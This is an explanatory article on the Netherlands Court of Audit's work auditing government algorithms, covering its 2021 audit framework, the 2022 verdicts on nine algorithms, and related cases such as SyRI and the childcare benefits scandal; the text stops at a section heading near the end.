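# The Netherlands Court of Audit's audits of government algorithms and AI

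## The Court of Audit, its leaders and why it began to audit algorithms

The Netherlands Court of Audit (Algemene Rekenkamer, hereafter the Court) is the country's national audit office, not a court of law. It checks whether central government spends public money economically, efficiently and effectively. It has also examined the algorithms that ministries and agencies use to carry out policy. The Court published a framework for auditing algorithms in 2021, tested nine government algorithms against it in 2022, and surveyed the AI systems of 70 government organisations in 2024.

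### What the Court may inspect and what it cannot do

The Court is a High Council of State, one of a small group of national bodies, including the two houses of parliament and the National Ombudsman, that safeguard the democratic rule of law. According to its *Position and powers*, the Court is independent of both government and parliament and decides for itself what to audit, though it usually agrees to requests from ministers or members of parliament if it can add something.

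The Court's powers come from the Constitution and the *Government Accounts Act 2016*, available in English on the public finance website Rijksfinanciën. Every year it must audit the ministries' annual reports and the financial management behind them, and present the results to parliament and the King by 1 June. It does this on Accountability Day, which the Court gives as the third Wednesday in May. It must also examine whether government policy is effective and efficient. Algorithms are a small part of the Court's work, which in 2024 covered 13 ministries with combined expenditure of €369.7 billion, according to its *Our insight into public money and government performance*.

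Under the Act, auditors may inspect all records and "other information carriers" anywhere in central government, and ministers must supply whatever information the Court considers necessary. This includes confidential material, which the Court may not put in a public report and can only send to parliament in confidence. The Court can also audit bodies outside the ministries that carry out a public task, such as the national police. It has no right to inspect the accounts of municipalities and provinces, even where they spend central government money. It can only ask them to cooperate, so it has little power to audit a city's own welfare algorithm.

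The Court publishes findings and recommendations, but it cannot give orders, and the Act gives it no power to fine a ministry or switch off an algorithm. According to a Court vacancy notice from about 2012, cabinet and parliament can decide to make improvements in response to its work. The minister has a right to comment before the Court adopts a report. The strongest measure in the Act is a formal objection to a ministry's financial or operational management, after which the minister has a month to propose remedies. If the Court maintains its objection and the matter concerns the legality of spending, the government must, within two months, send the House of Representatives a bill to indemnify the minister.

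The Dutch Data Protection Authority enforces privacy law and is the body that imposes fines. In December 2021 it fined the Tax and Customs Administration €2.75 million for years of unlawfully processing the nationality of childcare benefit applicants. Pinsent Masons' *Dutch tax authority handed record fine for discriminatory data processing* reports that the authority set aside its penalty policy, which normally limits such fines to €1 million, because the breach was so severe. The government accepted the fine, as Dachwitz reported in *Childcare benefits scandal*.

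The government also has its own auditors, the Auditdienst Rijk (Central Government Audit Service). A decree in the Staatsblad (2018), the Dutch official gazette for laws, makes the finance minister responsible for the service's organisation. According to an explanatory sheet from Rijksfinanciën, internal audit is one of the ways ministers and top officials control their own departments, while the Court stands outside them and supports parliament's control of the government.

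### The board and its presidents

Three ordinary members form the Court's board. When a seat becomes vacant, the board sends the House of Representatives a list of at least four candidates. The House may follow or ignore this list when it makes its nomination. Members are appointed by Royal Decree and can stay until they are 70. Only the Supreme Court can dismiss them. The minister of the Interior recommends one of the three as president.

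The president has little more say over a report than the other board members. The Act requires a majority vote and gives the president a casting vote only in a tie, which is unlikely with a full board of three. According to another vacancy notice of the Algemene Rekenkamer, each member is rapporteur for several audits, but the board as a whole makes the decisions. The standing orders in the Staatscourant (2004), which date from an earlier law, had members vote in order of appointment, newest first. A report on algorithms therefore belongs to the Court as a whole, even if one member signs the covering letter or presents it on stage.

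Arno Visser was president when the Court published its 2021 and 2022 algorithm reports. Visser joined the board on 15 January 2013, became president on 15 October 2015 and resigned effective 1 January 2023 to lead Bouwend Nederland, the construction industry's association. When the Netherlands Court of Audit (2022) announced the departure, fellow board member Ewout Irrgang credited Visser with making the Court more flexible and "data-driven".

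Irrgang has sat on the board since 1 September 2017 (Ministerie van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties, *Besluit van 19 augustus 2017*, 2017). As vice-president, Irrgang has often spoken for the Court on digital matters. Irrgang became acting president after Visser left, because the Act gives the president's tasks to the most senior ordinary member when the president is absent. The other remaining member was Barbara Joziasse.

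The House nominated Pieter Duisenberg as president on 9 May 2023. He had chaired the association of Dutch universities since 2017 and had earlier been a member of parliament for the liberal VVD party, where he took a particular interest in the control of public spending. His appointment was due to take effect on 1 September 2023 (Netherlands Court of Audit, 2023), and the board received him at a special meeting on 5 September (Netherlands Court of Audit, *Pieter Duisenberg starts as the new president*, 2023). He was therefore president during the 2024 survey of AI systems. He remains president in December 2026: NPO Radio 1's *Wat is de kritiek van de Algemene Rekenkamer op de begroting?* (2026) featured his criticism of the new budget on 22 September, and the Algemene Rekenkamer's home page carried no news of a successor in late November.

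### The terms the auditors use

The Court defines an algorithm broadly. *Speech Ewout Irrgang, Vice-President Netherlands Court of Audit* (Irrgang, 2021), given at a conference in The Hague on 30 November 2021, describes an algorithm as a set of rules and instructions that a computer follows automatically to solve a problem or answer a question. A ticket machine that asks for a traveller's age and then charges the child or adult fare runs an algorithm, even though it uses no artificial intelligence. Irrgang's own example was a simple decision tree, but a great deal can depend on it because it works out how much benefit a person receives and for how long.

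The Court's first inventory covered predictive and prescriptive algorithms. A predictive algorithm estimates what will happen, like a weather app that gives a 70% chance of rain. A prescriptive algorithm indicates what someone should do, like a route planner that sends a driver off the motorway to avoid a jam.

A learning algorithm derives its rules from patterns in past data. For example, an email company might train a spam filter on a million old messages and then leave it unchanged. A self-learning algorithm keeps changing while people use it. The glossary of Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) defines it as one that learns from experience and alters its own workings without explicit programming. A self-learning spam filter adjusts itself whenever its user moves a message to the junk folder, so a filter that passed an auditor's test in March may work differently by June.

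The Court uses "bias" to mean an undesirable systematic deviation in an algorithm's outcomes, for everyone or for particular people or groups. A bathroom scale that adds two kilos to every reading is biased, and so is dictation software that makes more mistakes with one regional accent than with others.

European law requires a data protection impact assessment (DPIA), a written analysis of privacy risks, for some uses of personal data. The Algemene Rekenkamer's *Datagedreven selectie van aangiften door de Belastingdienst* (2019) lists the four parts of the government's template. A swimming pool that wants cameras in its corridors would have to describe what it will record and why, show that it has a legal basis and a real need, assess the consequences for swimmers, and say how it will address them, for instance by deleting the footage after a week.

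IT general controls are the basic safeguards around a computer system, whatever the system does. In a pharmacy, they would include personal logins that keep the cashier out of the medical files, testing of new software before installation, and a nightly backup.

### The 2019 audit of tax returns

On 11 June 2019 the Court published its audit of how the Tax and Customs Administration selects returns for checking. The administration receives 12 million income tax returns a year and cannot check them all. It used to rely on selection rules that its staff drew from tax law. One rule selects any return that deducts more than 10% of income for charitable gifts. The administration had begun to add risk models, which learn from past corrections, estimate the percentage chance that each return contains an error, and rank the returns so that inspectors can start with the riskiest.

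The Court examined two of these models. The VAT refund model worked well. Inspectors found errors in 34% of the returns they checked, up from 17% under the old rules. They also checked more returns, 40,000 a year instead of 32,000, and the administration estimated the extra revenue at about €60 million a year. The Court could not make the same comparison for income tax, because the administration used the model and the old rules side by side.

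The developers of the income tax model had trained it only on corrections that brought in money, so it found people who had paid too little, while people who had paid too much were discovered only by accident. This affected more than their tax bills, because the government also uses a person's registered income to set benefits, student finance and contributions to long-term care. The Netherlands Court of Audit's *Tax and Customs Administration books good results using risk models* (2019) reported that the state secretary for Finance had promised to adapt the models.

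Inspectors also complained, in effect, that the score came without an explanation. They had to work through an entire return to find out what might be wrong with it, and they often ignored the model for business owners' returns and went back to the old rules. The Court treated this mainly as an efficiency problem and recommended models that predict errors in one specific part of a return.

The Court's verdict on privacy and fairness was mild. Francine Giskes, then a board member, commented that the auditors had seen no signs of unethical profiling or of some groups of taxpayers facing more checks than others. Giskes also signed the letter that brought the report to parliament, as acting president, though Visser was president at the time. The board had adopted the report a week earlier (Algemene Rekenkamer, 2019). Her reassurance covered only the two models that the Court had examined, and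 even in those the auditors found things to fix. Staff were instructed not to email files out of the data department, but in practice they could still send them anywhere. The administration told the Court that it had since blocked this.

The audit shows how bias can enter an algorithm unintentionally. One candidate variable was whether a taxpayer had a recently issued citizen service number. This was a proxy, a seemingly neutral variable that stands in for a sensitive characteristic, because the people with new numbers are newborns and migrants, and newborns rarely file tax returns. The department replaced it with whether this was someone's first return, which also applies to people born in the Netherlands. The Court of Audit declined to say that this had removed the risk of profiling. A project leader and a privacy officer were weighing the gain in accuracy against the unequal treatment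 without any government-wide standard to guide them. The Court recommended that the tax administration, and perhaps central government as a whole, draw up a standard.

### SyRI and the childcare benefits scandal

Eight months later the lack of safeguards became a legal matter in a judgment on SyRI (Systeem Risico Indicatie, or System Risk Indication), a government instrument for detecting fraud with benefits, allowances and taxes. Human Rights Watch's *Dutch Ruling a Victory for Rights of the Poor* (2020) describes it as an automated program that analysed a wide range of personal data to predict how likely people were to commit fraud. Civil society groups and two private individuals sued the state, and the trade union confederation FNV joined them. The state argued that the SyRI legislation contained enough privacy safeguards.

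On 5 February 2020 the judges disagreed. They accepted that fighting fraud was a legitimate aim, but the European Convention on Human Rights requires a fair balance between such an aim and respect for private life. According to the Hague District Court's *SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights*, the decisive ground was that the use of SyRI was "insufficiently transparent and verifiable". The legislation therefore had no binding effect. The ruling covered only one law, but the same test could cause problems for any ministry that cannot explain how its algorithm singles people out.

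The childcare benefits scandal was far larger. The tax administration, which also pays out benefits, wrongly treated thousands of parents as fraudsters and demanded large sums back from them. It used a risk model to score applications for the likelihood of errors. Amnesty International's *Dutch childcare benefit scandal an urgent wake-up call to ban racist algorithms* (2021) describes the model as self-learning, with no meaningful human oversight, and reports that it flagged people without Dutch nationality more often than Dutch nationals. A civil servant had to review each flagged case by hand but received no information on why the score was high, and so had little basis for correcting it. Income tax inspectors in the 2019 audit had faced much the same lack of explanation, but they could fall back on rules they understood, and at worst they lost time.

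A parliamentary report found institutional bias and authorities that hid information from parliament or misled it, according to an article in the AI Incident Database, and Prime Minister Mark Rutte's government resigned in January 2021. In a letter to the House, the Court said it had studied the administration of these benefits since they were introduced in January 2005 and had informed the House about it several times. But the model in the scandal was not one of the two that the Court had examined in 2019.

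### How the Court itself explained its first algorithm audit

In a speech in November 2021, Irrgang gave the Court's reasons for its 2021 report on algorithms. The Court has a duty to audit the primary processes of government, and algorithms were taking over parts of them, with the risk that those processes would become a black box. The Court also wanted to be useful to the organisations that carry out policy, and to bring some facts into the public debate. Irrgang mentioned regular concern in the media and in parliament about discrimination, and a news report from the week before about a discontinued tax office algorithm that had checked people on lower incomes more often. SyRI and the benefits scandal explain why people listened. They are also plausible causes of the audit, but Irrgang named neither.

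The auditors began by asking the ministries which predictive and prescriptive algorithms they used. The ministries listed 86. About a third of these made decisions automatically, all of them in simple administrative tasks. The Court found no fully self-learning algorithms, whereas Amnesty described the benefits model as self-learning. The two accounts may both be right, because the inventory depended on what the ministries reported about themselves at the time, and Amnesty was writing about the years of the scandal.

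The Court then looked closely at three cases: a decision tree that recommended which benefit applications deserved an extra check, an assessment system that produced information on schools for inspectors, and a facial recognition system that let people into a building or site. Irrgang reported that the auditors had been able to examine all three, and concluded that algorithms "are not black boxes for us". The Court, unlike citizens, has specialists and a legal right to see everything. The same audit found that people did not know whom to approach with a question about an algorithm, or how to report wrong data or object to an outcome. Staff often developed algorithms on the job, and senior ministry officials had no information about it.

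The report drew interest abroad, and Irrgang mentioned conversations with the audit offices of South Korea and India. They were most interested in the method. When the work began, the Netherlands still had no framework for auditing algorithms, a gap the Court had also encountered during the 2019 tax audit, so the auditors assembled their own from existing standards and guidelines. It included questions on governance, data and models, privacy, IT general controls and ethics. By the time of the speech, they were applying it to a new set of government algorithms, and the Court was looking at housing benefits as a first case for including algorithms in its yearly financial audits.

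## What the 2021 framework requires of a government algorithm

The Court adopted its first report on algorithms, *Aandacht voor algoritmes* (Algemene Rekenkamer, 2021), on 14 January 2021 and sent it to the House of Representatives on 26 January. The English translation is *Understanding algorithms* (Netherlands Court of Audit, 2021). Most of the report covers an inventory of the algorithms in use and a trial of the audit framework on three of them. The framework is an appendix.

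### What the ministries reported

The auditors relied on each ministry to report its most important predictive and prescriptive algorithms that substantially affected what the government did or decisions about particular cases, people or businesses. The form had room for ten, though the Court meant this number only as a guide. The ministries reported 86 algorithms, of which 29 made decisions automatically and 57 did not. No more than 10% counted as sophisticated, on a scale from decision trees to deep learning. With deep learning, even an expert struggles to see which details in the data weighed most.

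Half of the algorithms automated office routines or applied simple legislation. A quarter helped staff run their operations. One of these finds objects in sonar images of the seabed before a hydraulic engineering project. The remaining quarter predicted risks so that officials knew which cases to examine. The Ministry of Foreign Affairs, for example, used one to separate visa applications that were likely to succeed from complex or high-risk ones. The Court saw little risk to citizens in the office routines and operational tools. It warned that risk predictions could rest on unlawful profiles, discriminate because of hidden limitations in the data, or influence the official making the decision.

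The Algemene Rekenkamer described the inventory as self-reported and did not check whether the lists were complete. It would have had little to check them against, because almost every ministry, and the government's chief information officer, admitted to having no central list. The ministries also had no shared definition of an algorithm and interpreted the request differently. The ministry responsible for culture stated in its completed copy of the Algemene Rekenkamer's questionnaire, *Vragenlijst Zicht op Algoritmes*, that its central department, the National Archives and the national library used algorithms. The ministry's own assessment, which may be right, was that these had no impact on government action or individual decisions.

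One of the Court's conclusions goes further than its evidence. It wrote that algorithms made automatic decisions only in simple administrative tasks that had no effect on private citizens. Its example is a grant scheme for owners of listed homes, in which an algorithm uses a decision tree to determine whether an owner is entitled to money and, according to the ministry's questionnaire, calculates the amount. Being refused a grant surely affects an owner. Elsewhere in the report the Court wrote of "no substantial impact", which is easier to defend.

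### Sixty-three questions in four parts

An auditor starts with seven general questions, such as whether the algorithm uses personal data, whether it learns, and whether it advises people or acts without them. The answers determine which of the framework's 63 audit questions apply. For example, a decision tree of hand-written if-then rules has no hyper-parameters (settings that developers choose before training a model), so an auditor can skip the question about how the developers chose them.

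| Part | Main sources | Questions | Example, in short |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governance and accountability | COBIT, an international standard for managing IT | 8 | Do people know who is responsible for the algorithm? |
| Model and data | Scientific literature and everyday machine-learning practice | 24 | Did the developers keep training data and test data apart? |
| Privacy | The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European privacy law | 15 | Has the organisation carried out a DPIA, if it needs one? |
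| IT general controls | ISO/IEC 27002, an international security standard, and the Dutch government's own security baseline | 16 | Does someone update access rights when an employee leaves? |

The governance questions are about whether anyone is in charge of the algorithm. An organisation needs a clear purpose for it, regular risk assessments, enough expertise and written agreements with suppliers. One risk the framework lists is that outside experts build an algorithm and leave, taking their knowledge with them.

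The part on model and data is the longest. In *Developing an Audit Framework for Algorithms*, published in the journal of the international organisation of audit offices, the Court's auditors Meijer-van Leijsen, Verhulst and two colleagues call it the hardest part to develop, because most of the innovation in algorithms happens here. Some of the questions are technical. For instance, auditors must check for target leakage, which occurs when a model uses information that becomes available only after the outcome. A model that predicts which patients will need surgery would do very well in tests if its data included visits to the surgical ward, but it would be useless at the family doctor's, where those visits haven't happened yet. Other questions need no mathematics, such as whether anyone has updated a model that was built on last year's legislation.

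Under privacy, an organisation must show that it has a legal basis for using the data, uses no more than it needs, and makes the algorithm's logic and consequences clear to the people concerned. The IT questions cover passwords, logs, back-ups and separate accounts for managers. They are also relevant to concerns about discrimination, because anyone who can change the code or the data unnoticed can also change the outcomes.

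The framework includes seven ethical principles, grouped under human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness, and explainability. The Court took most of them from European Commission documents. It did not write separate questions on ethics, but printed the number of each principle beside the framework questions to which it relates.

In the row on biased data, for example, the risk is that the data are biased, and the audit question is whether they are free of bias. The numbers beside it refer to the principles that the algorithm takes account of diversity in the population and does not discriminate, and that its developers considered its impact on society and the environment. Suppose that inspectors used to visit businesses in one neighbourhood twice as often as elsewhere. They would have recorded more violations there even if those businesses broke the rules no more often than others, and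 a model trained on those records would send inspectors back to the same neighbourhood. An auditor would want evidence that the developers had looked for this bias, for example by comparing violations per visit rather than per business.

The row sets no threshold above which a deviation counts as bias, so the auditor has to judge. The numbers linking questions to principles are also incomplete. A separate question under privacy, on whether the data and the model lead to discrimination, is numbered for data protection but not for fairness. The Court also offers the framework as a spreadsheet that users can filter by principle, and anyone using the printed numbers to find the fairness questions would miss this one. The principle that people must be able to check an algorithm's decisions is listed beside only one of the 63 questions.

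At the end, the auditor gives scores that together show how far the organisation has reduced the risks. How much the risks matter depends on how sophisticated the algorithm is and how it affects citizens. The framework is not a law, but some of its questions, especially those on privacy, rest on legal duties. Others rest on professional standards or good practice.

### The trial on three algorithms

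The Court tried out the questions on the three algorithms that Irrgang described in the November 2021 speech. The decision tree combined information about an applicant and a sponsor into a score and assigned the application to a fast, regular or intensive track. The assessment system scored an object on four indicators, compared it with statutory standards and alerted inspectors to objects that deviated. The facial recognition system compared a camera image with a passport photograph, and someone had to check any mismatch.

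The purpose was to improve the framework, so the Court published no verdict on any single algorithm and usually did not reveal which one it was describing. One owner had documented its algorithm's principles and requirements for years, while another provided little explanation in its documents. All three algorithms more or less met the privacy requirements, though in one case the public could not find enough detail. Privacy experts, programmers and data specialists had often helped to develop the algorithms, but lawyers and policy advisers were usually absent. Organisations also put far more time and energy into building algorithms than into maintaining them.

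IT general controls had the worst results. Two of the three owners could not show that they had the risks sufficiently under control. Outside organisations, including a shared service organisation within the public sector, managed two of the algorithms. The officials assumed that these suppliers had proper safeguards but could not give the auditors proof, at least not at short notice. Without it, the ministry could not know whether the safeguards existed.

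In another case, two of the Court's requirements conflicted. To comply with privacy law, an organisation had not kept the data its algorithm used. An external company had checked the data beforehand, but the auditors no longer could, so they could not establish whether the algorithm was fair. The Court reported that independent auditors would like an exception in privacy law for complex algorithms. Such an exception would also mean that the government kept sensitive data for longer.

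### Does an algorithm have to be a black box?

The Court concluded that an algorithm "does not have to be a black box". It argued that developers decide how explainable an algorithm will be, and that an algorithm can even be easier to check than a person's judgement, because its instructions are written down. The trial offers some support for this. According to Meijer-van Leijsen and colleagues, the auditors could assess the risks of the facial recognition system even though it used neural networks, the type of model that people most often call a black box. However, none of the three algorithms in the trial was self-learning, which the Court acknowledged made them easier to explain.

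The Court also said that it could examine and assess all the algorithms in the inventory. But it assessed only three against the framework, and for those it could not check one set of data or verify many of the IT controls. Understanding an algorithm's logic is not enough to establish that it works properly.

Officials who use an algorithm may not see what an auditor can see. One of the three algorithms flagged a problem with an application but gave no reason. The agency designed it this way so that staff would investigate for themselves instead of copying the computer's answer. The Court had some sympathy for such choices, noting that too much explanation can influence decision-makers and that openness can help fraudsters. But reviewers in the childcare benefits scandal also saw a warning without a reason. Withholding the reason probably works only if staff have the time and information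 to do a real check.

Citizens have the least insight into how government algorithms work, and this problem has persisted. On 5 December 2026, Dagblad010's *Dienst Toeslagen gebruikt nog bekritiseerd algoritme* (2026) reported that the benefits agency was still using an unregistered algorithm, so citizens could not check how it worked.

### The dispute over one standard for all

Almost all the ministry officials who answered the questionnaire wanted a single set of guidelines for algorithms. Officials from three ministries objected that generic standards would not work because the risks differ from one algorithm to another. The Court replied that the risks in its trial had been fairly generic. The trial covered only three algorithms, a small sample for that claim, even if the Court chose them for their different techniques. The framework partly addresses the objection, since auditors select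 the questions that fit the context.

In its own 2023 framework, the government included only rules that apply broadly and acknowledged that one document could not cover every obligation in fields such as health care. The Court had based most of its privacy questions on the GDPR, but police data partly fall under other laws. A common set of requirements therefore seems possible, but some organisations will need additional ones.

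### Six recommendations and the government's answer

Raymond Knops, the State Secretary for the Interior, replied on behalf of the cabinet on 22 December 2020, after reading a draft. His letter, *Conceptrapport 'Aandacht voor algoritmes'* (Ministerie van BZK, the interior ministry, 2020), is friendly. He accepted the conclusions, although the five he listed were all reassuring, such as the attention to privacy and the absence of black boxes. He had reservations about the recommendations.

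| The Court's recommendation | Knops's response | The Court's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Publish clear, consistent definitions and quality requirements | Work is under way, but ministries and agencies also have their own needs | Officials in almost every ministry want more uniformity, and it leaves room for tailored solutions |
| Inform citizens about algorithms and tell them where to ask questions | The government is refining its guidelines and developing a human rights impact assessment | A good start, but the government should inform the public actively and early |
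| Record agreements on the use of algorithms and monitor compliance | Ministries have already worked on this together | Agreements must be consistent, verifiable and binding |
| Turn the audit framework into practical quality requirements | The government is doing so with the Court and its own auditors, but must study the workload and feasibility | Welcome, and data quality matters for every algorithm, not only for AI |
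| Involve all relevant disciplines in development | This is already the norm, and the right mix depends on staff, money and time | The auditors did not see enough of it in practice |
| Make sure officials know how well the IT general controls work | Extra reports can help, but they also add to the workload | The owner must actually safeguard security and continuity |

Knops also complained that the Court had drawn general conclusions from three cases and so had not done justice to good examples elsewhere in government. The Court's reply did not address this directly. He had a point, because readers could not tell from the general findings which of the three owners had done well. But some of the most serious findings, such as the missing central lists, came from the wider inventory. Knops also disputed the impression that the government had used SyRI widely, and asked for more insight into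 how much room ministries have to experiment. The Court answered that neither experiments nor citizens' rights should come at the other's expense.

### The government's own Algorithm Framework

The recommendation to turn the audit questions into quality requirements had the most visible result. In July 2023 the interior ministry published *Implementatiekader 'Verantwoorde inzet van algoritmen'* (2023), the first version of what is now the Algoritmekader (Algorithm Framework). It builds on the Court's framework, among other sources, and uses the Court's definition of an algorithm. It is intended for all levels of government, including municipalities, which the Court cannot inspect, and covers both purchased algorithms and those the government develops itself.

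The Court's questions help an auditor judge an algorithm that is already in use. The Algoritmekader is for everyone in government, especially those who develop, introduce, test or account for algorithms. It lists norms under seven themes, gives the risk behind each norm, suggests measures and marks legal obligations with an asterisk. For human control, for example, an organisation can involve a person in every decision, have someone supervise an automatic process and step in, or put someone in overall command with the power to override the system.

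The first version was explicitly not a checklist. Taking a recommended measure did not necessarily meet the legal obligation, and organisations had to decide for themselves what else they needed. This is sensible advice for developers but gives auditors little to test against. In September 2024 the Algemene Rekenkamer told parliament that the set of norms was still unfinished, more than three and a half years after the recommendation. The ministry also still had to adapt it to the AI Act, the EU's law on artificial intelligence, while the organisations that carry out policy badly needed clear guidelines.

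A year later the government promised a version of the Algoritmekader that auditors could use. State Secretary Eddie van Marum set out the plan in *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties* (Ministerie van BZK, 2025). An independent IT auditor would judge whether an organisation met the norms, and its leaders would then answer to elected representatives, such as a city council. The Central Government Audit Service would first investigate whether the framework was practical and auditable.

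The Algoritmekader has become a standard reference within government. The second version of the *Impact Assessment Mensenrechten en Algoritmes* (2026), a human rights assessment for algorithms, refers users to it for the main legal requirements. The *GenAI compliance FAQ*, the interior ministry's (BZK) guidance on generative AI, refers users to it for further information. The Dutch Data Protection Authority (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens) has urged the new cabinet to invest in the Algoritmekader.

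The Algoritmekader is a standard reference, but Gemeente.nu, a news site for municipalities, reported in *Algoritmekader vaak papieren werkelijkheid, ingekochte algoritmes blinde vlek* (October 2026) that it was often unknown and too complex, and that purchased algorithms were a blind spot. The Court had found the same problem with purchased algorithms in its trial, when officials could only refer the auditors to their suppliers.

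### Other auditors and later versions

The Court wanted other auditors to use its questions. Two days after publication it held a webinar for more than 300 participants, and it discussed the framework with the Dutch professional bodies for accountants and IT auditors. In 2023 the Central Government Audit Service, the Auditdienst Rijk, published its own algorithm framework.

The Court put an English spreadsheet, *Audit framework for algorithms* (2021), online for colleagues abroad, under a licence that lets others adapt it for non-commercial purposes. Meijer-van Leijsen and colleagues presented the work to foreign audit offices and invited them to try it and report back. Poland's audit office keeps a copy of the English report on one of its websites. This is evidence of interest, but it does not show that a foreign office has used the Dutch questions to audit an algorithm.

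The Court applied the framework to nine more algorithms and reprinted it in its 2022 report. The framework seems to have changed little since. In December 2025 the source list of the online version, the Algemene Rekenkamer's *Bronnen*, still contained nothing published after 2020. The AI Act dates from 2024, so an auditor who wants to test a system against it will have to find its requirements elsewhere.

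## How nine algorithms fared in the 2022 audit

On 18 May 2022, the Court published its verdicts on nine algorithms, together with its yearly accountability audit of the ministries. Three algorithms met the requirements of the 2021 framework and six did not. The full Dutch report is the Algemene Rekenkamer's *Algoritmes getoetst* (2022), and the Court's English page about it is the Netherlands Court of Audit's *An Audit of 9 Algorithms used by the Dutch Government* (2022).

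### How the Court chose and judged the algorithms

The auditors began with the inventory from the 2021 report and added algorithms from press reports, the National Ombudsman and their own colleagues. They looked for algorithms that had a large effect on people or businesses, and for those most likely to be used improperly. They also wanted a mix of policy fields and techniques, and considered only algorithms in operation. Six of the nine failed, but because the auditors selected for risk, the same failure rate can't be assumed for all government algorithms. The Court warned against drawing general conclusions from the results about the government, or even about the organisations involved.

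Each organisation had to explain how it limited every risk in the framework and supply documents as proof. At least two auditors rated each safeguard as effective, partly effective or not effective. They then rated the residual risk, the risk that remains after the safeguards, as low, medium or high. An ineffective safeguard meant a high residual risk unless the context or another measure lowered it. Before settling the scores, the auditors showed them to the organisation and considered its comments and any extra documents.

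An algorithm failed if the residual risk was high on even one key element. The Court's summary chart lists twelve, from the division of responsibilities to back-ups. The rule is strict and hides large differences, because an owner that could not prove it controlled access to the system received the same verdict as one with problems in almost every part. The chart does little to show these differences, since it uses the same colour for medium and high risk.

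### The nine verdicts

In the table, an algorithm that "partly decides" can approve some applications without an official. One that "supports" only supplies information.

| Organisation | What the algorithm does | Technique | Role | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Central Office for Motor Vehicle Driver Testing | Assesses whether people are medically fit to drive | Simple | Partly decides | Pass |
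| Central Judicial Collection Agency | Finds the name and address for a traffic fine from the number plate | Simple | Supports | Pass |
| Benefits Intelligence Agency | Sends municipalities signals for checking welfare payments | Simple | Supports | Pass |
| Netherlands Enterprise Agency | Assesses claims for COVID-19 business support | Simple | Partly decides | Fail |
| Benefits agency | Assesses applications for housing benefit | Simple | Partly decides | Fail |
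| Social Insurance Bank | Assesses applications for the state pension | Simple | Partly decides | Fail |
| Directorate-General for Migration | Searches for earlier registrations of a foreign national | Simple | Supports | Fail |
| National Office for Identity Data | Checks the quality of passport photos | Complex | Supports | Fail |
| Police | Forecasts where and when incidents are likely | Complex | Supports | Fail |

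All three algorithms that passed were technically simple, but so were four of the six that failed. The traffic fines algorithm, which passed, sends a number plate to the vehicle registry and receives the owner's name and address. The collection agency had written down what service it expected from the registry and regularly monitored disruptions and performance.

A pass means that an organisation has the risks under control, not that the outcomes are correct. The Benefits Intelligence Agency compares files and alerts a municipality if, for example, someone seems to receive welfare from two municipalities at once. In the Tweede Kamer's *Lijst van vragen en antwoorden* (2022), a list of government answers to the House of Representatives, the government acknowledged that it had no figures on how often municipalities acted on these alerts or how often the alerts were right.

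### A claim for COVID-19 support, step by step

The Court followed one of the nine algorithms, a risk model, through its whole process. The Netherlands Enterprise Agency used it to assess claims for the Tegemoetkoming Vaste Lasten (TVL, an allowance for fixed costs), which supported businesses that lost turnover because of the coronavirus measures.

A business stated how much turnover it expected to lose, and the model compared this with data the government already had, such as the business's VAT returns. If the amount was low and nothing suggested misuse, the model approved the claim and the business received its money within five days. The model never rejected a claim by itself. An official took over if the amount was high, the figures did not match, the business had misuse on its record, or the case was complicated, for instance because the company had changed hands. The model flagged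 points to check, such as missing or contradictory data, but the official examined the whole claim, could ask for more information, and made the decision.

A flagged business still had to wait longer for money it might urgently need. According to the Tweede Kamer list, the agency decided 49% of 722,000 applications within a week and 96% within eight weeks, and paid out more than €8 billion. The government estimated that without the model the agency would have needed over 400 extra full-time staff in the busiest weeks.

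These figures measure speed. The Court found that the agency had not analysed the differences between what businesses applied for and what it granted, so it was unclear whether it had approved and rejected the right claims. The failing verdict rested mostly on IT controls rather than on this missing analysis.

The TVL model was one of four algorithms in the audit that partly made decisions with a direct effect on applicants. The other three dealt with housing benefit, state pensions and driving licences, which matter a great deal to the people who apply for them. This is further evidence against the Court's 2021 conclusion that automatic decisions had no effect on private citizens.

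Applicants have some protection, because the algorithm decides only when a claim meets all the conditions, and an official handles the rest. They also receive an explanation and can object. But the protection is incomplete, because the driver-testing algorithm can refer someone for a further medical examination without an official's involvement, although an official always reviews a refusal.

### A black box by contract

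The National Office for Identity Data uses software to help officials judge passport photos. The software checks whether the head is centred and the right size, and whether the eyes are level. The office had left the software's development and management to a supplier without clear agreements in the contract. It did not know which variables the software used and could not check whether the software still worked properly, and the Court concluded that the algorithm had become a black box to the office.

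The contract, rather than the technique, was the main reason the office lacked insight into how the software worked. The Court had access to the models in the audit and could usually explain in outline how they worked. Without such insight, the office could not rule out that the software rejected photos of people of certain nationalities more often.

The Ministerie van BZK's *Reactie op rapport 'algoritmes getoetst'* collects the replies of the six organisations that failed the audit. In its reply, the office largely accepted the findings. It had since set requirements for the supplier and arranged to be told of any changes to the algorithm before they were made. It added that an official always makes the final decision and that nobody had complained. The lack of complaints is weak evidence, because an applicant with a rejected photo cannot see whether other groups fare better. Comparing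 rejection rates across groups would be a better test.

The Directorate-General for Migration had also outsourced its algorithm and could not show that the supplier controlled the risks. The software compares a new arrival's details with those of people already registered and returns a matching percentage. The state secretary for Justice questioned why the Court considered such a simple search risky and how it could be biased. A search that tolerates spelling differences might be biased by working better for names from some languages than from others. This is speculation, but the directorate could have tested it. The state secretary accepted that he was still responsible for the outsourced algorithm and promised an impact analysis.

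### Missing checks for bias

In most cases the organisations did not check for bias and did not necessarily have the expertise to do so. A model can repeat the patterns of past checks. In the Court's example, past investigations concentrated on people who secretly lived with a partner. If mostly women committed this type of fraud, a model trained on records of those investigations would send inspectors to women more often.

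The Court did not establish that any of the nine algorithms discriminated, but it wrote that it could not rule this out for some of them. Six organisations used no variables, such as nationality, that encourage discrimination. The Social Insurance Bank and the Benefits agency did use related information, but needed it to apply the law. The state pension, for instance, depends on how many years a person has lived or worked in the Netherlands. The identity office did not know which variables its software used.

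Leaving out sensitive variables does not remove bias from old data, so the Court recommended comparing outcomes between groups during development and use.

Some organisations also neglected the more basic check of comparing an algorithm's input with its output. They assumed that everything was fine if the system gave no error messages, but someone's application can disappear without causing one.

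### Weak access controls and two missing DPIAs

All six organisations that failed did not know whether only the right employees could see the data or change the algorithm. At the Enterprise Agency, the Benefits agency and the Social Insurance Bank, IT controls were the main problem.

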